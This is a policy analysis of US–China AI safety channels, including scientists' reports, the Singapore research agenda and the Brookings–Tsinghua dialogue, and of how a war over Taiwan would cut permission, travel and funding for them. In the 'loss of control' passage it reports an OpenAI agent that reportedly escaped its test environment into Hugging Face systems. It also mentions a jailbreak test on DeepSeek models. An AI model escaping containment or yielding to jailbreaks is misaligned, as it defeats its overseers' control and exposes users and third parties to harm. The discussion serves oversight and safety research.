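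Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full control over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues. The US government declined to back the 2026 edition while China supported it, according to the newsletter post *Disappointed But Not Surprised*. Americans still helped to write it. In peacetime, then, an American academic can contribute to such a report without Washington's support. A Tsinghua professor is much less likely to be able to do so if Beijing has publicly refused to take part.

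Singapore organises a more practical exercise. In May 2026, a few days after Trump left Beijing, it brought researchers together for two days to agree on which safety problems most needed work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work for Chinese organisations and four for American ones. Contributors came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. IDAIS has never published a signatory list with so many companies on it.

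The agenda proposes harder tests of AI hacking ability, ways to make dangerous knowledge difficult to put back into a model, and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, while avoiding matters of state. Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can share much of this work without much harm to their competitive position, at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. That seems right for tests of whether a model will shut down when told to, but it is less convincing for tests of hacking ability, because a good test also helps developers measure their progress in building better hacking tools.

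The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two can come from any one country, so the panel offers little direct contact between Chinese and American scientists. Its first report informed a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

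These seemingly separate projects share many people. All four IDAIS founders sit on the Singapore steering committee. Ng and Stephen Casper both contributed to the international report and the Singapore document. Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the IAPS proposal for the incident channel, contributed in Singapore. Scott Singer, an author of the international report, also convenes unofficial policy dialogues, according to a Carnegie Endowment page by Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In peacetime this overlap saves time because participants already know each other. In a war, one Chinese order barring a dozen senior researchers from foreign contact could damage several projects at once.

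### Joint papers and open models

Scientists can also write together without an international secretariat. *Open problems in frontier AI risk management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has 29 authors, including Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was also a joint paper, with authors from Chinese and Western institutions. A long list of authors is weak evidence of close contact, because some may only have commented on a draft. Two researchers who spend six months debugging the same experiment will know each other much better.

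Most published research involves no contact between US and Chinese scientists, but Chinese institutions read the shared reports closely. Liu and Yuan (2026) published an analysis, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, for a Fudan University centre within three weeks of the 2026 international report. China Daily highlighted its finding that Chinese open models had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases.

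Researchers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because they can download the trained parameters and run experiments that the developer never thought of. In 2025 CAISI, the American testing body, did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when tested with a common jailbreaking method, which uses prompts written to get around safety training. The figure for comparable American models was 8 per cent. CAISI published the results, so DeepSeek's engineers could learn about the weakness from a foreign government without speaking to it. But they might have dismissed the report as an attack on a competitor, because CAISI used it to warn readers about using Chinese models.

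This exchange is lopsided because many of the strongest Chinese models are open, while the most capable American ones are mostly closed. American specialists can examine Chinese systems in detail, but Chinese specialists have to rely more on papers and whatever limited access American companies allow. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A Chinese laboratory studying the best open model may therefore not see how the American systems that worry Beijing most behave.

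### Reading without meeting

If fighting began over Taiwan, the next IDAIS meeting would probably be among the early cancellations. Meetings have been four to eleven months apart, so the organisers could leave the date open without announcing anything while they waited to see whether Chinese participants could still get permission to travel. The participants would need permission for a video meeting too.

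The shared reports might last longer because the authors can send drafts by email and the secretariats are in other countries. A Chinese contributor could also drop out quietly while the rest finished the work. The report would still be useful to readers in China, though it would contain less about Chinese systems and Beijing could more easily dismiss it as a Western document.

Published papers would probably keep circulating in a war, and readers can check some of their claims, unlike those in a hotline message. If an American paper reports that a certain change to an open model removes its safeguards, a laboratory in Shanghai can download the model, make the change and test the result without having to trust the authors or their government.

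However, scientists can't use a public paper to pass on a warning that must stay secret. In the second week of a war, for example, the Shanghai laboratory might discover that a popular open model can take control of a type of pump used by water companies in both countries. Publishing the details would help the water companies protect themselves, but it would also show attackers what to do. If a researcher emailed a friend at Berkeley instead, Chinese investigators might treat the message as help for the enemy, and the friend might suspect a trick. The researcher would be safest telling a Chinese agency and leaving the decision to others. The warning would then have to go through the incident channel or some other official line, and the laboratory's openness in peacetime would be of little help.

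Governments can also restrict what their scientists publish. They could order laboratories to submit papers for review, classify work on hacking and biology, or forbid companies to release new model weights. A company with military contracts might decide without an order that openness had become too risky. People could still use papers and weights they had already downloaded. The London statement and the Singapore document both describe the irreversibility of releasing model weights as a danger, but it would also let safety researchers on the other side keep using existing models after a wartime ban.

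Each side can also learn from what the other stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were trying to build a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If American laboratories suddenly stopped publishing tests of how well AI can hack, Chinese analysts would probably notice within weeks. They could not tell whether the laboratories had found something alarming or were only following a new publication rule, and in a war they might well assume the former.

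## The think-tank dialogues

Several American and Chinese research institutes bring former officials and security scholars together in private. Scientists can explain how an AI system might fail, but these participants usually know more about how a government would react. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety group, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run the best documented one, on AI in national security.

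### Fourteen rounds since 2019

The idea came up in July 2019 at the World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing. After a session on AI, Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who then led the Tsinghua centre. The two teams first met that October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at a public webinar in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

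Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the same event that the founders feared an arms race in which each country built military AI because the other was doing so, with hardly any contact to explain what it was building or why. They began with two countries because Meserole and others thought that rules on nuclear weapons had also started between the superpowers and spread from there.

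The teams had held 14 rounds by February 2026, mostly in third countries. The table lists four recent ones, using the organisers' own accounts.

| Round | Date and place | Attendance, both sides | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 18 February 2024, Munich | Not given | The first six terms of a glossary |
| 10th | 16–17 June 2024, Bali | More than 30 | 23 terms, the new government talks, a simulated crisis |
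| 13th | 15–16 November 2025, Dubai | More than 30 | Risk tiers, "loss of control", non-state groups, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14th | 11–12 February 2026, Munich | More than 40 | "Loss of control", risk tiers, misuse by non-state groups, biological and nuclear security |

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American side. The Chinese side draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, who also meet among themselves between rounds. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), speakers and session chairs in Bali included Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security, a military lawyer from a Beijing university and a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University.

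There is no public sign of a fifteenth round. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarized the project in June 2026, when the count was still 14. It had not changed by 18 August, when Tsinghua CISS posted the report on its website. By December, ten months had passed since Munich, a long gap for a group that had recently been meeting about every five months. But the teams also seem to have gone nine months without a round in 2025, and they may have met without announcing it.

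### What happens in a round

For the first few years, the teams published nothing about their meetings. Meserole said this privacy helped build trust, as did dinners and side conversations.

Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they have a reason to cut corners too, because a careful country would fall behind a reckless one. A competent Chinese memo weakens that argument, though it doesn't prove that the Chinese military acts on what the experts know.

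The glossary grew out of misunderstandings over basic terms. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published, rather than trying to agree on one for each term. One of the first six terms was "autonomous weapons systems". The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, China used a much narrower definition, which requires that nobody can stop the weapon after launch. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order is therefore autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but may not be under China's. Two officials could agree to ban autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether the ban covers that drone.

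The teams published the glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The paper calls the glossary a modest contribution, but one likely to survive political trouble because each side can use it at home.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios. The first were short written hypotheticals, meant to get people away from their prepared remarks. Later came full war games in which Americans and Chinese played together, trying to contain an escalation started by an AI error during a conventional war. Schneider wrote the accidents so that nobody could tell which country had caused them. The Chinese team sometimes supplied the scenario, and Schneider said that comparing the two sides' scenarios showed what each feared most.

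Participants spent much of the last two rounds on "loss of control", a term that is less clear than it sounds. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, September 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers contained it with help from an open Chinese model. Experts could disagree over whether this was a loss of control, because the agent left the environment it was supposed to stay in, or a malfunction, because people stopped it. If the two governments used the incident channel, they would need to know which of these they meant.

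Experts at both rounds also worked on sorting AI risks into tiers. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that those in Dubai used specific cases to discuss what measures each risk needed, and ran exercises on non-state groups and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in Munich they also compared ways of training AI systems so that people keep control of them. Neither account describes the tiers, so outsiders can't judge how close the two sides came to agreeing on them.

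The organisers describe the last step, briefing governments, only in general terms. In Bali the participants spoke of giving the official talks "intellectual support". Without knowing who received which paper, it is hard to say whether any minister read one.

### Who pays for it

Hass and Kahl wrote in 2024 that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the dialogue. Minderoo is the charity of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose company sells most of its iron ore to China. In January 2025 Kahl said the project would not be possible without Minderoo's support.

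It is less clear who pays now. Tsinghua thanked Minderoo after the Bali round but named no funder in its reports on Dubai and the latest Munich meeting. *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists $100,000 for a US–China AI dialogue organised by Brookings. That would not cover flights and hotels for a meeting of 40 people, which would cost $160,000 at a guess of $4,000 a head, before interpreters' fees. Minderoo may well still be the main donor, but it last appeared publicly in that role almost two years ago.

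Private money has helped in peacetime because neither government had to approve a budget for talking to the other. But if one foundation in Perth pays most of the bills, it could end the meetings by withdrawing its funding, even without a crisis.

### Interest and trust

The teams moved to video during the pandemic and kept going after China broke off military talks over Taiwan in 2022 and after the balloon dispute of 2023. They held nine rounds between October 2019 and February 2024, an average of one about every six and a half months, though there may have been a long gap after a particular crisis.

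Brookings attributes this to mutual interest. Edelman, the former US official, said the two governments don't trust each other on AI, but both worry that it could lead them into a conflict by accident.

Other members place more weight on trust. Meserole spoke of building a "high trust" setting inside a low-trust relationship, and said that having already met in person was a great advantage to the participants during the pandemic. If mutual interest had been enough, it would not have mattered whether they knew each other before the video calls. The two accounts are consistent if Edelman was talking about trust between governments and Meserole about trust among the thirty or so participants.

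Mutual interest also doesn't predict which channels will stay open, even though it gives people a reason to talk. The two governments had the same interest in avoiding an AI accident after the Geneva talks of May 2024, but did not hold another official session for more than two years. They had an even stronger interest in avoiding accidents at sea in August 2022, when China cancelled military dialogues.

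The dialogue probably also lasted because it demanded little of the governments, committed them to nothing and took place out of sight, so neither gained much by stopping it. A government that wants to show anger cancels something the other side and the newspapers will notice. The organisers had their own reasons to continue, since a long-running dialogue brings a think tank donors and contacts.

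Xiao gave three reasons of her own at the webinar. Both teams thought the subject was extremely important and that the two countries could not risk a misunderstanding about it. They also had a precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five main nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of difficult work. She added that new sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold. Her colleague Dong Ting recalled a time when serious discussion between the two countries had become increasingly difficult, but the work on terminology still gave the teams a reason to meet. The AI glossary may have been partly a way to keep meeting when harder subjects were too sensitive.

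### Did it prepare the ground for Geneva and Lima?

Most of those who say the dialogue helped bring about official agreements took part in it or paid for it. Hass and Kahl wrote shortly before the Geneva talks that the teams had worked quietly, partly to help prepare for direct dealings between the two governments. Writers from the Tsinghua centre said in China-US Focus that unofficial dialogues had laid "an important foundation" for official ones. Kahl was more careful about Lima, saying that human control of nuclear launch decisions was one area where the teams had agreed and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest said at the same event that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

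Forrest's version is the least likely, because the glossary came out only three months before Lima and none of its first six terms was about nuclear command.

The best evidence that the dialogues had some influence is in Hass and Kahl's article. They write that the two teams already shared an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. China's government was then refusing to say so to Washington, and it kept refusing for months. The Chinese experts may have helped to change their government's mind. Or they may have known that officials accepted the principle but didn't want to give the Americans a promise without getting something in return. In that case, American negotiators could still have learned from the dialogue that Beijing objected to the terms rather than the principle.

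But the Lima agreement had other causes. The US had made its own, stronger commitment in 2022, while Kahl was still at the Pentagon, and then pressed China directly, so it didn't need to get the idea from a think tank. The agreement has since influenced the dialogues in turn. In Dubai, the teams used it as a starting point for talks about AI and nuclear weapons.

The case for the Geneva talks is weaker, and Hass gives the strongest evidence against it. In 2026 he called the talks "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. He and a co-author had warned earlier, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, that without common objectives the talks could become another forum for airing grievances. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also blames a mismatch between the American technical experts and the Chinese foreign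 policy experts, who wanted export controls lifted.

Evidently, neither delegation had learned from five years of unofficial talks what the other was coming to discuss. The talks might still have made it easier for the presidents to agree to a meeting, but Biden and Xi might well have agreed even if Brookings had never contacted Fu. By the time they agreed, ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government, Henry Kissinger had publicly urged the two countries to hold talks on AI, and both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks earlier.

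### Other policy dialogues

Other institutes hold talks that deal with AI alongside different subjects. Some of these attract more senior people than the Brookings meetings do.

The Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British group that mediates in conflicts, held their third US–China dialogue on strategic security in Beijing in December 2025. The China–United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong supported it (CUSEF, 2025). The participants discussed deterrence, crisis prevention, and how AI affects nuclear security. The Americans included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Ellis, who once commanded US nuclear forces. One of the Chinese experts works at the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. This group may know more than any gathering of computer scientists about whether an AI fault could make a nuclear force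 look as if it were preparing to fire.

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which has close ties to the Foreign Ministry, runs a dialogue entirely about AI. According to CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025), Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former head of research and strategy, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, led the American side of a video meeting in February 2025. The Chinese team included a former ambassador to Washington, a senior vice president of Baidu, and Xue Lan, who also signs the scientists' statements.

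The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) holds a yearly dialogue on the digital economy with the China–US Green Fund (NCUSCR, 2025). In October 2025 the two sides discussed AI, chips and mobile networks, and wrote joint recommendations for their governments. The committee's separate talks on strategic security are older, and their fifteenth annual meeting took place in Guizhou the same month (*NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*). The security talks' stated purpose is to manage competition and prevent crises, so they could take up an AI incident even if AI is not a regular subject.

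One semi-official dialogue also covers AI. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held its third meeting in August 2026, and about 40 people attended (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*). Chinese officials took part, which makes it easier for ideas to reach the government but harder for anyone to speak freely.

Little public information exists about Carnegie's own meetings. Founders Pledge lists $100,000 for Carnegie China, but the dialogues that Carnegie's Scott Singer convenes do not publish a regular bulletin as Tsinghua does. Carnegie has been clearer about what such meetings are for. In July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that it matters more for each country to get better at building AI safely than for the two to agree on the same rules. It would leave sensitive exchanges, such as warnings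 of new threats, to the governments and use unofficial dialogues for the rest. On that view, a round of talks could succeed without an agreement if, for example, a Chinese engineer learned a better way to test AI.

| Dialogue | Backer | Latest documented meeting | Frequency | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandview–Inter Mediate | CUSEF | Beijing, December 2025 | Third meeting | AI and nuclear security, among other subjects |
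| Foreign affairs institute's AI dialogue | Not stated | Video, February 2025 | Third meeting | All of it |
| National Committee–Green Fund | Not stated | Beijing, October 2025 | Yearly | One of several digital subjects |
| National Committee strategic security talks | Not stated | Guizhou, October 2025 | Yearly | Not stated |
| Party International Department–Asia Society | Not stated | Beijing, August 2026 | Third meeting since 2023 | One subject among several |
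| INHR–CACDA session | €115,000, listed by Founders Pledge | Not stated | Not stated | AI and biological risks |
| Carnegie | $100,000 for Carnegie China, listed by Founders Pledge | Not stated | Not stated | AI safety and policy |

INHR is a non-governmental group that works on diplomacy, and CACDA is China's arms control association. Four of the five meetings with a known place or format were in mainland China, and the other was by video. Brookings and Tsinghua are unusual in preferring to meet in third countries. Most of the other dialogues therefore depend on Americans getting Chinese visas and being willing to be in China when relations turn bad.

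### Do the participants just repeat official positions?

The 2025 webinar gives sceptics some support. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, nobody volunteered an answer. Schneider eventually said that Washington had published its policies while the group was still waiting for similar public statements from China. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, later said that China was restraining itself from an arms race, which is close to what a Chinese diplomat would say. In an essay in the Tsinghua report of June 2026, Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but suggests no similar change for Beijing.

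What people say at a public event, with both governments probably watching, is poor evidence of what they say at a private dinner in Dubai. Even in public, the Chinese participants disagree. Lu said that current methods will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe they will. By September 2026 she had also written that Beijing had yet to explain publicly what it wanted from the new official talks.

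In his essay in the June report, Sun Chenghao, another member of the Tsinghua team, writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits there. He proposes breaking nuclear decisions into steps and looking for the risks in each. This would cover the parts of the process that the Lima statement leaves out, such as early warning. Neither president has said anything so specific in public. Sun also suggests using unofficial dialogues to work out whether human control should extend to other powerful weapons.

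The second complaint, that the Chinese side isn't independent, is correct, and Tsinghua isn't the only reason. A speaker in Bali came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western analysts link to China's Ministry of State Security. CUSEF's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first chief executive and later a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body. But the American teams also include many former officials, and at least one participant in Bali worked for a Pentagon university. As with the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, the Chinese experts' official ties may be part of the reason to meet them. An independent Chinese scholar could be more candid but much less useful if no official would listen to them.

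The same ties do limit what Americans can learn, because they cannot easily tell whether a Chinese expert is offering a personal view, testing an idea for a ministry or passing on a message. Even a good idea from an unofficial meeting still needs someone with authority to take it up. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October 2026 that a "green light from the top" in Beijing matters for official talks.

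Participants could also share too much. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that experts could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their country's AI can do. This is plausible when company staff attend. Someone who asks how to stop a model from hacking a power station may reveal that a model has nearly done so. The obvious precaution is to choose subjects that give little away, such as definitions and crisis procedures, but those are also the easiest to discuss for years without making progress.

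Participants have started to worry about the consequences of taking part. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that American and Chinese researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She wanted safe venues, online or in third countries, that people could attend without fearing it would make their future travel more difficult. She wrote this three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, in one of the friendlier periods of recent years.

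### A message between the teams

Suppose fighting has begun around Taiwan and an American AI agent has accidentally shut down part of a Chinese port. A senior member of the Brookings team could write to a Tsinghua colleague within minutes to say that nobody had ordered the shutdown. The colleague might believe the message because they have known the sender for six or seven years, and could tell officials in Beijing that the sender had been honest before.

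But the sender would know only what Washington had told them. A former official no longer sees intelligence reports and can't be sure the navy wasn't behind the intrusion. If the denial turned out to be false, the sender would lose their reputation in Beijing, even if they had passed it on in good faith. The Tsinghua colleague would also take a risk by vouching for an American in the middle of a battle.

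In their war games, the two teams have rehearsed almost exactly this situation, in which an AI error during a conventional war looks like an attack. But the officers on duty in Beijing during a real incident would probably not have taken part in those games.

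## How fighting would stop permission, travel and money

Private contacts would probably lose permission first, because an official can withdraw it in an afternoon without announcing anything. An American could email an old colleague at Tsinghua without a visa or a grant, but the colleague might need permission to reply. Travel would mostly stop within days of the start of fighting. Money would usually last for months, partly because cancelled meetings cost very little.

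### How Chinese institutions give permission

Chinese universities and institutes control foreign contact through *shenpi* ("review and approve"). Scholars apply for approval of each event with foreigners from their employer's international office, and sometimes from a government department. Many universities want the application fifteen days before a foreign-run online meeting and three months before one the scholar is organising, according to *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (Zhang, 2022). A 2015 education ministry rule limits work trips to five days in one country and groups to six people. These limits allow a two-day meeting in Munich or Dubai, but a Chinese expert could not easily stay on for a fortnight to help with a crisis.

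In 2019 the ministry let 75 leading universities approve their own staff's trips abroad. Zhang points out that university administrators may be no more lenient than the ministry was. Jia Qingguo, a former dean at Peking University, complained in 2021 that some institutions require approval for every meeting with a foreigner, a second Chinese colleague in the room and a written record afterwards. Some allow only two meetings a year with the same foreigner. *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that experts have missed conferences because approval came too late. Zhang treats Jia's examples as anecdotes and attributes many of the travel limits to Xi's campaign against corruption rather than hostility towards foreigners.

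In a crisis, the waiting time alone could stop a meeting. If the Brookings team proposed an emergency video call on the third day of a blockade, a fifteen-day rule would mean their Tsinghua colleagues could join on day eighteen at the earliest. Leaders in Beijing who wanted the call could have the rule waived within an hour. But without instructions from them, a university administrator would have little to gain by approving the call and could be in serious trouble if it went badly. The administrator could block it simply by leaving the application unanswered.

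China's dispute with Japan is the best evidence of how fast it withdraws permission for unofficial talks. Ren Xiao, writing for Brookings, dates the dispute to 7 November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Japan's parliament how the country might respond to a conflict over Taiwan. Ten days later, the Japanese organiser of the Tokyo–Beijing Forum said its Chinese partner, a state publishing group, had asked to postpone the event, according to The Japan Times (2025). Scholars and other public figures from both countries were due to meet in Beijing that Saturday. The forum had met every year since 2005, and the organiser said no earlier dispute had stopped it.

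There was no fighting at the time, so ten days may be too long an estimate for a war. But the forum was a well-known public event in Beijing, which made it an obvious thing to cancel. A private meeting abroad might last longer, especially if officials found it useful. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, says that after Beijing cut military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial dialogues to suggest how the talks might resume. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says in the same piece that such dialogues need some government support on both sides.

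### Limits on AI researchers' trips

China has been tightening control over AI specialists' travel since at least early 2025. That February, the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to Taipei Times (2025). Officials feared that travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. GZERO Media (2025) described the instructions as warnings from local officials rather than a formal ban.

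By May 2026, Chinese authorities had gone beyond warnings and required top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that employers were asking some researchers to hand over their passports. Senior researchers at public universities and nuclear scientists had faced travel limits for longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. In September the authorities extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report that Tserkovny relayed.

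Most of this rests on anonymous sources, and the controls are not a complete ban. Yao and Zhang, the two Tsinghua founders of IDAIS, both went to London in April 2026. But the controls apply to the engineers who would know most about a failing Chinese model, and China imposed them during a fairly friendly period because it feared leaks. In a war, Beijing could keep these people at home without a new rule, because officials could stop approving trips and companies would already hold some of the passports.

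Separately, a State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets ministries formally ban citizens from leaving China who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The text, in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), sets no time limit for these bans and lets officials impose them without telling the person if notice could affect national security.

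Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers, read the power narrowly. They say it requires a violation, and that a person's job or employer is not enough. They also say an employer's approval doesn't protect a traveller from a ministry's ban. But Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Timewell (2026) had found no reported use of the power by 6 November, so neither reading has been tested much.

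Another article of the same regulation may matter more in a war. It directs ministries to publish alerts about armed conflicts, and immigration officers to dissuade citizens, when necessary, from going to the most dangerous countries. China's State Council presents this as protection for travellers, and in peacetime it probably is. If China rated the United States as highly dangerous after fighting began, border officers could cite the article to turn scientists back without accusing them of anything.

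### What holds Americans back

Americans would lose permission more slowly and less evenly than their Chinese counterparts, because they answer to different employers and no single office approves every scholar's foreign contacts. An AI company could tell its staff to stop attending meetings the day fighting began, while a private think tank might decide that the meetings had become more important.

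Some restraints exist already. USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a working group on American study in China, reports that several state laws severely limit or forbid dealings with China, and that public universities in those states have cancelled study trips. It also found that students widely believe time in China would keep them from getting a security clearance, the government's approval to handle secrets. The group focused mainly on students and social scientists, but clearances matter even more to the many former officials in the think-tank dialogues. Clearance holders generally have to report private foreign trips in advance and get their agency's approval, so a security officer could quickly block a retired general's trip.

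Congress can restrain people without passing a law. In March 2025 the chairman of the House committee on China wrote to six universities asking for details about their Chinese students and research ties. Such a letter doesn't forbid anything, but a university president who received one while American sailors were dying near Taiwan would probably ask professors involved in US–China talks to pause them.

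The US government can also restrict the Chinese side. Since October 2019, Chinese officials have had to notify the State Department before visiting American universities, research institutes and national laboratories, according to NAICU (2019), an association of private colleges. Such restrictions would mainly affect semi-official dialogues.

Foreign participants can also withdraw without an order. On 31 December 2025, Japanese business groups put off a January visit to Beijing because they thought the political climate made it too difficult, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Biz Delegation Postpones Beijing Visit* (2025). They acted almost eight weeks after Takaichi's remarks, whereas the forum's Chinese organisers had taken ten days. American institutions might take about as long as the Japanese groups in a crisis without fighting, but would surely move faster once people were being killed.

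### Visas, warnings and detention

Each government decides whether the other's citizens may enter, and can cancel visas it has already issued. The United States has done this to people who would be useful in a crisis. Good Authority describes how visa restrictions affected Wu Baiyi, a crisis-management specialist who had studied China's reaction to the 1999 embassy bombing. Under the September regulation, Chinese immigration officers must enforce entry bans against foreigners on Beijing's sanctions lists.

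A travel warning is less direct but can work almost as fast. On 14 November 2025, a week after Takaichi spoke, China advised its citizens not to visit Japan, though it never closed its airspace to the country. Several Chinese airlines offered full refunds the next day (CGTN, *Chinese airlines offer free cancellations for Japan-bound flights following travel advisory*, 2025). Passengers cancelled more than 500,000 tickets between 15 and 17 November (Chen, *Chinese Airlines Refund Over 500,000 Tickets to Japan in Three Days*, 2025). By early December the airlines had dropped dozens of routes (CGTN, *Takaichi Fallout*, 2025).

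State Department travel warnings limit travel mostly through universities and insurers, which often refuse to cover trips to places the department considers dangerous. The department lowered its warning for China to the second-lowest of four levels in November 2024, after Beijing released three Americans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The department could raise the warning to the top level within a day.

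Fear of arrest would keep many people away even with valid visas. Chinese police detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for a think tank, nine days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in December 2018. They held him for nearly three years. China detained the American political analyst Min Zin in Yunnan in June 2026. Washington says China is holding him improperly, while Beijing says he is suspected of breaking the law.

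CFR also warns that China's anti-espionage law defines state secrets broadly. In wartime, an American in Beijing who asked how a Chinese model had failed a safety test could look like a spy. Chinese visitors to the United States would fear similar suspicion.

### Flights and the airspace around Taiwan

The Council on Foreign Relations counted 89 non-stop flights a week between the United States and China, down from 340 before the pandemic. Fighting near Taiwan would not automatically stop these flights, because those between Beijing and the American west coast normally pass well north of the island. When China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, airlines cancelled or rerouted flights near the island for a few days and then resumed them.

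The governments themselves would stop the flights. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Britain banned the Russian airline Aeroflot the same day. The European Union announced on 27 February that it was closing its airspace to Russian aircraft, and on 1 March President Biden announced an American ban. All three announced their bans within five days, although none of them was fighting Russia. If American and Chinese forces were firing at each other, both countries would probably close their airspace within hours.

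### What video calls and neutral countries can replace

A video call removes the need for visas, flights and hotels, and the risk of being imprisoned by the other side, but it still requires permission. Peking University's notice of 20 August 2020 requires teachers and students to seek approval fifteen days before an online event, even if foreigners run it, according to Human Rights in China (HRIC 2020). Zhang found nearly identical rules at universities in different parts of the country, which suggests that the government coordinated them.

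Officials used this control in March 2022, when they pressed Chinese scholars to withdraw from online panels at an international conference, according to The China Project's *Chinese government pressures scholars to withdraw from online panels at international conference*. One academic told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2022), that the authorities were now blocking topics that had once seemed non-political. Organisers of a wartime call on AI accidents therefore couldn't count on its technical subject to keep officials from blocking it.

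Video also changes what people can say. If a Chinese professor joins from a university office, the Americans can't see who else is in the room, and some institutions would want a colleague there anyway. Scott Kennedy and Wang Jisi of Peking University visited each other's countries during the pandemic, when travel was very hard. Their *Breaking the Ice* argues that direct contact between the two societies is necessary for stable relations, though it may not be enough. Kennedy said that without travel, Beijing and Washington become "two echo chambers" (Xu, 2023, *Scholars call for more travel to boost US-China ties*). A new group that first met on a screen during a war would lack the head start that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had when they moved to video.

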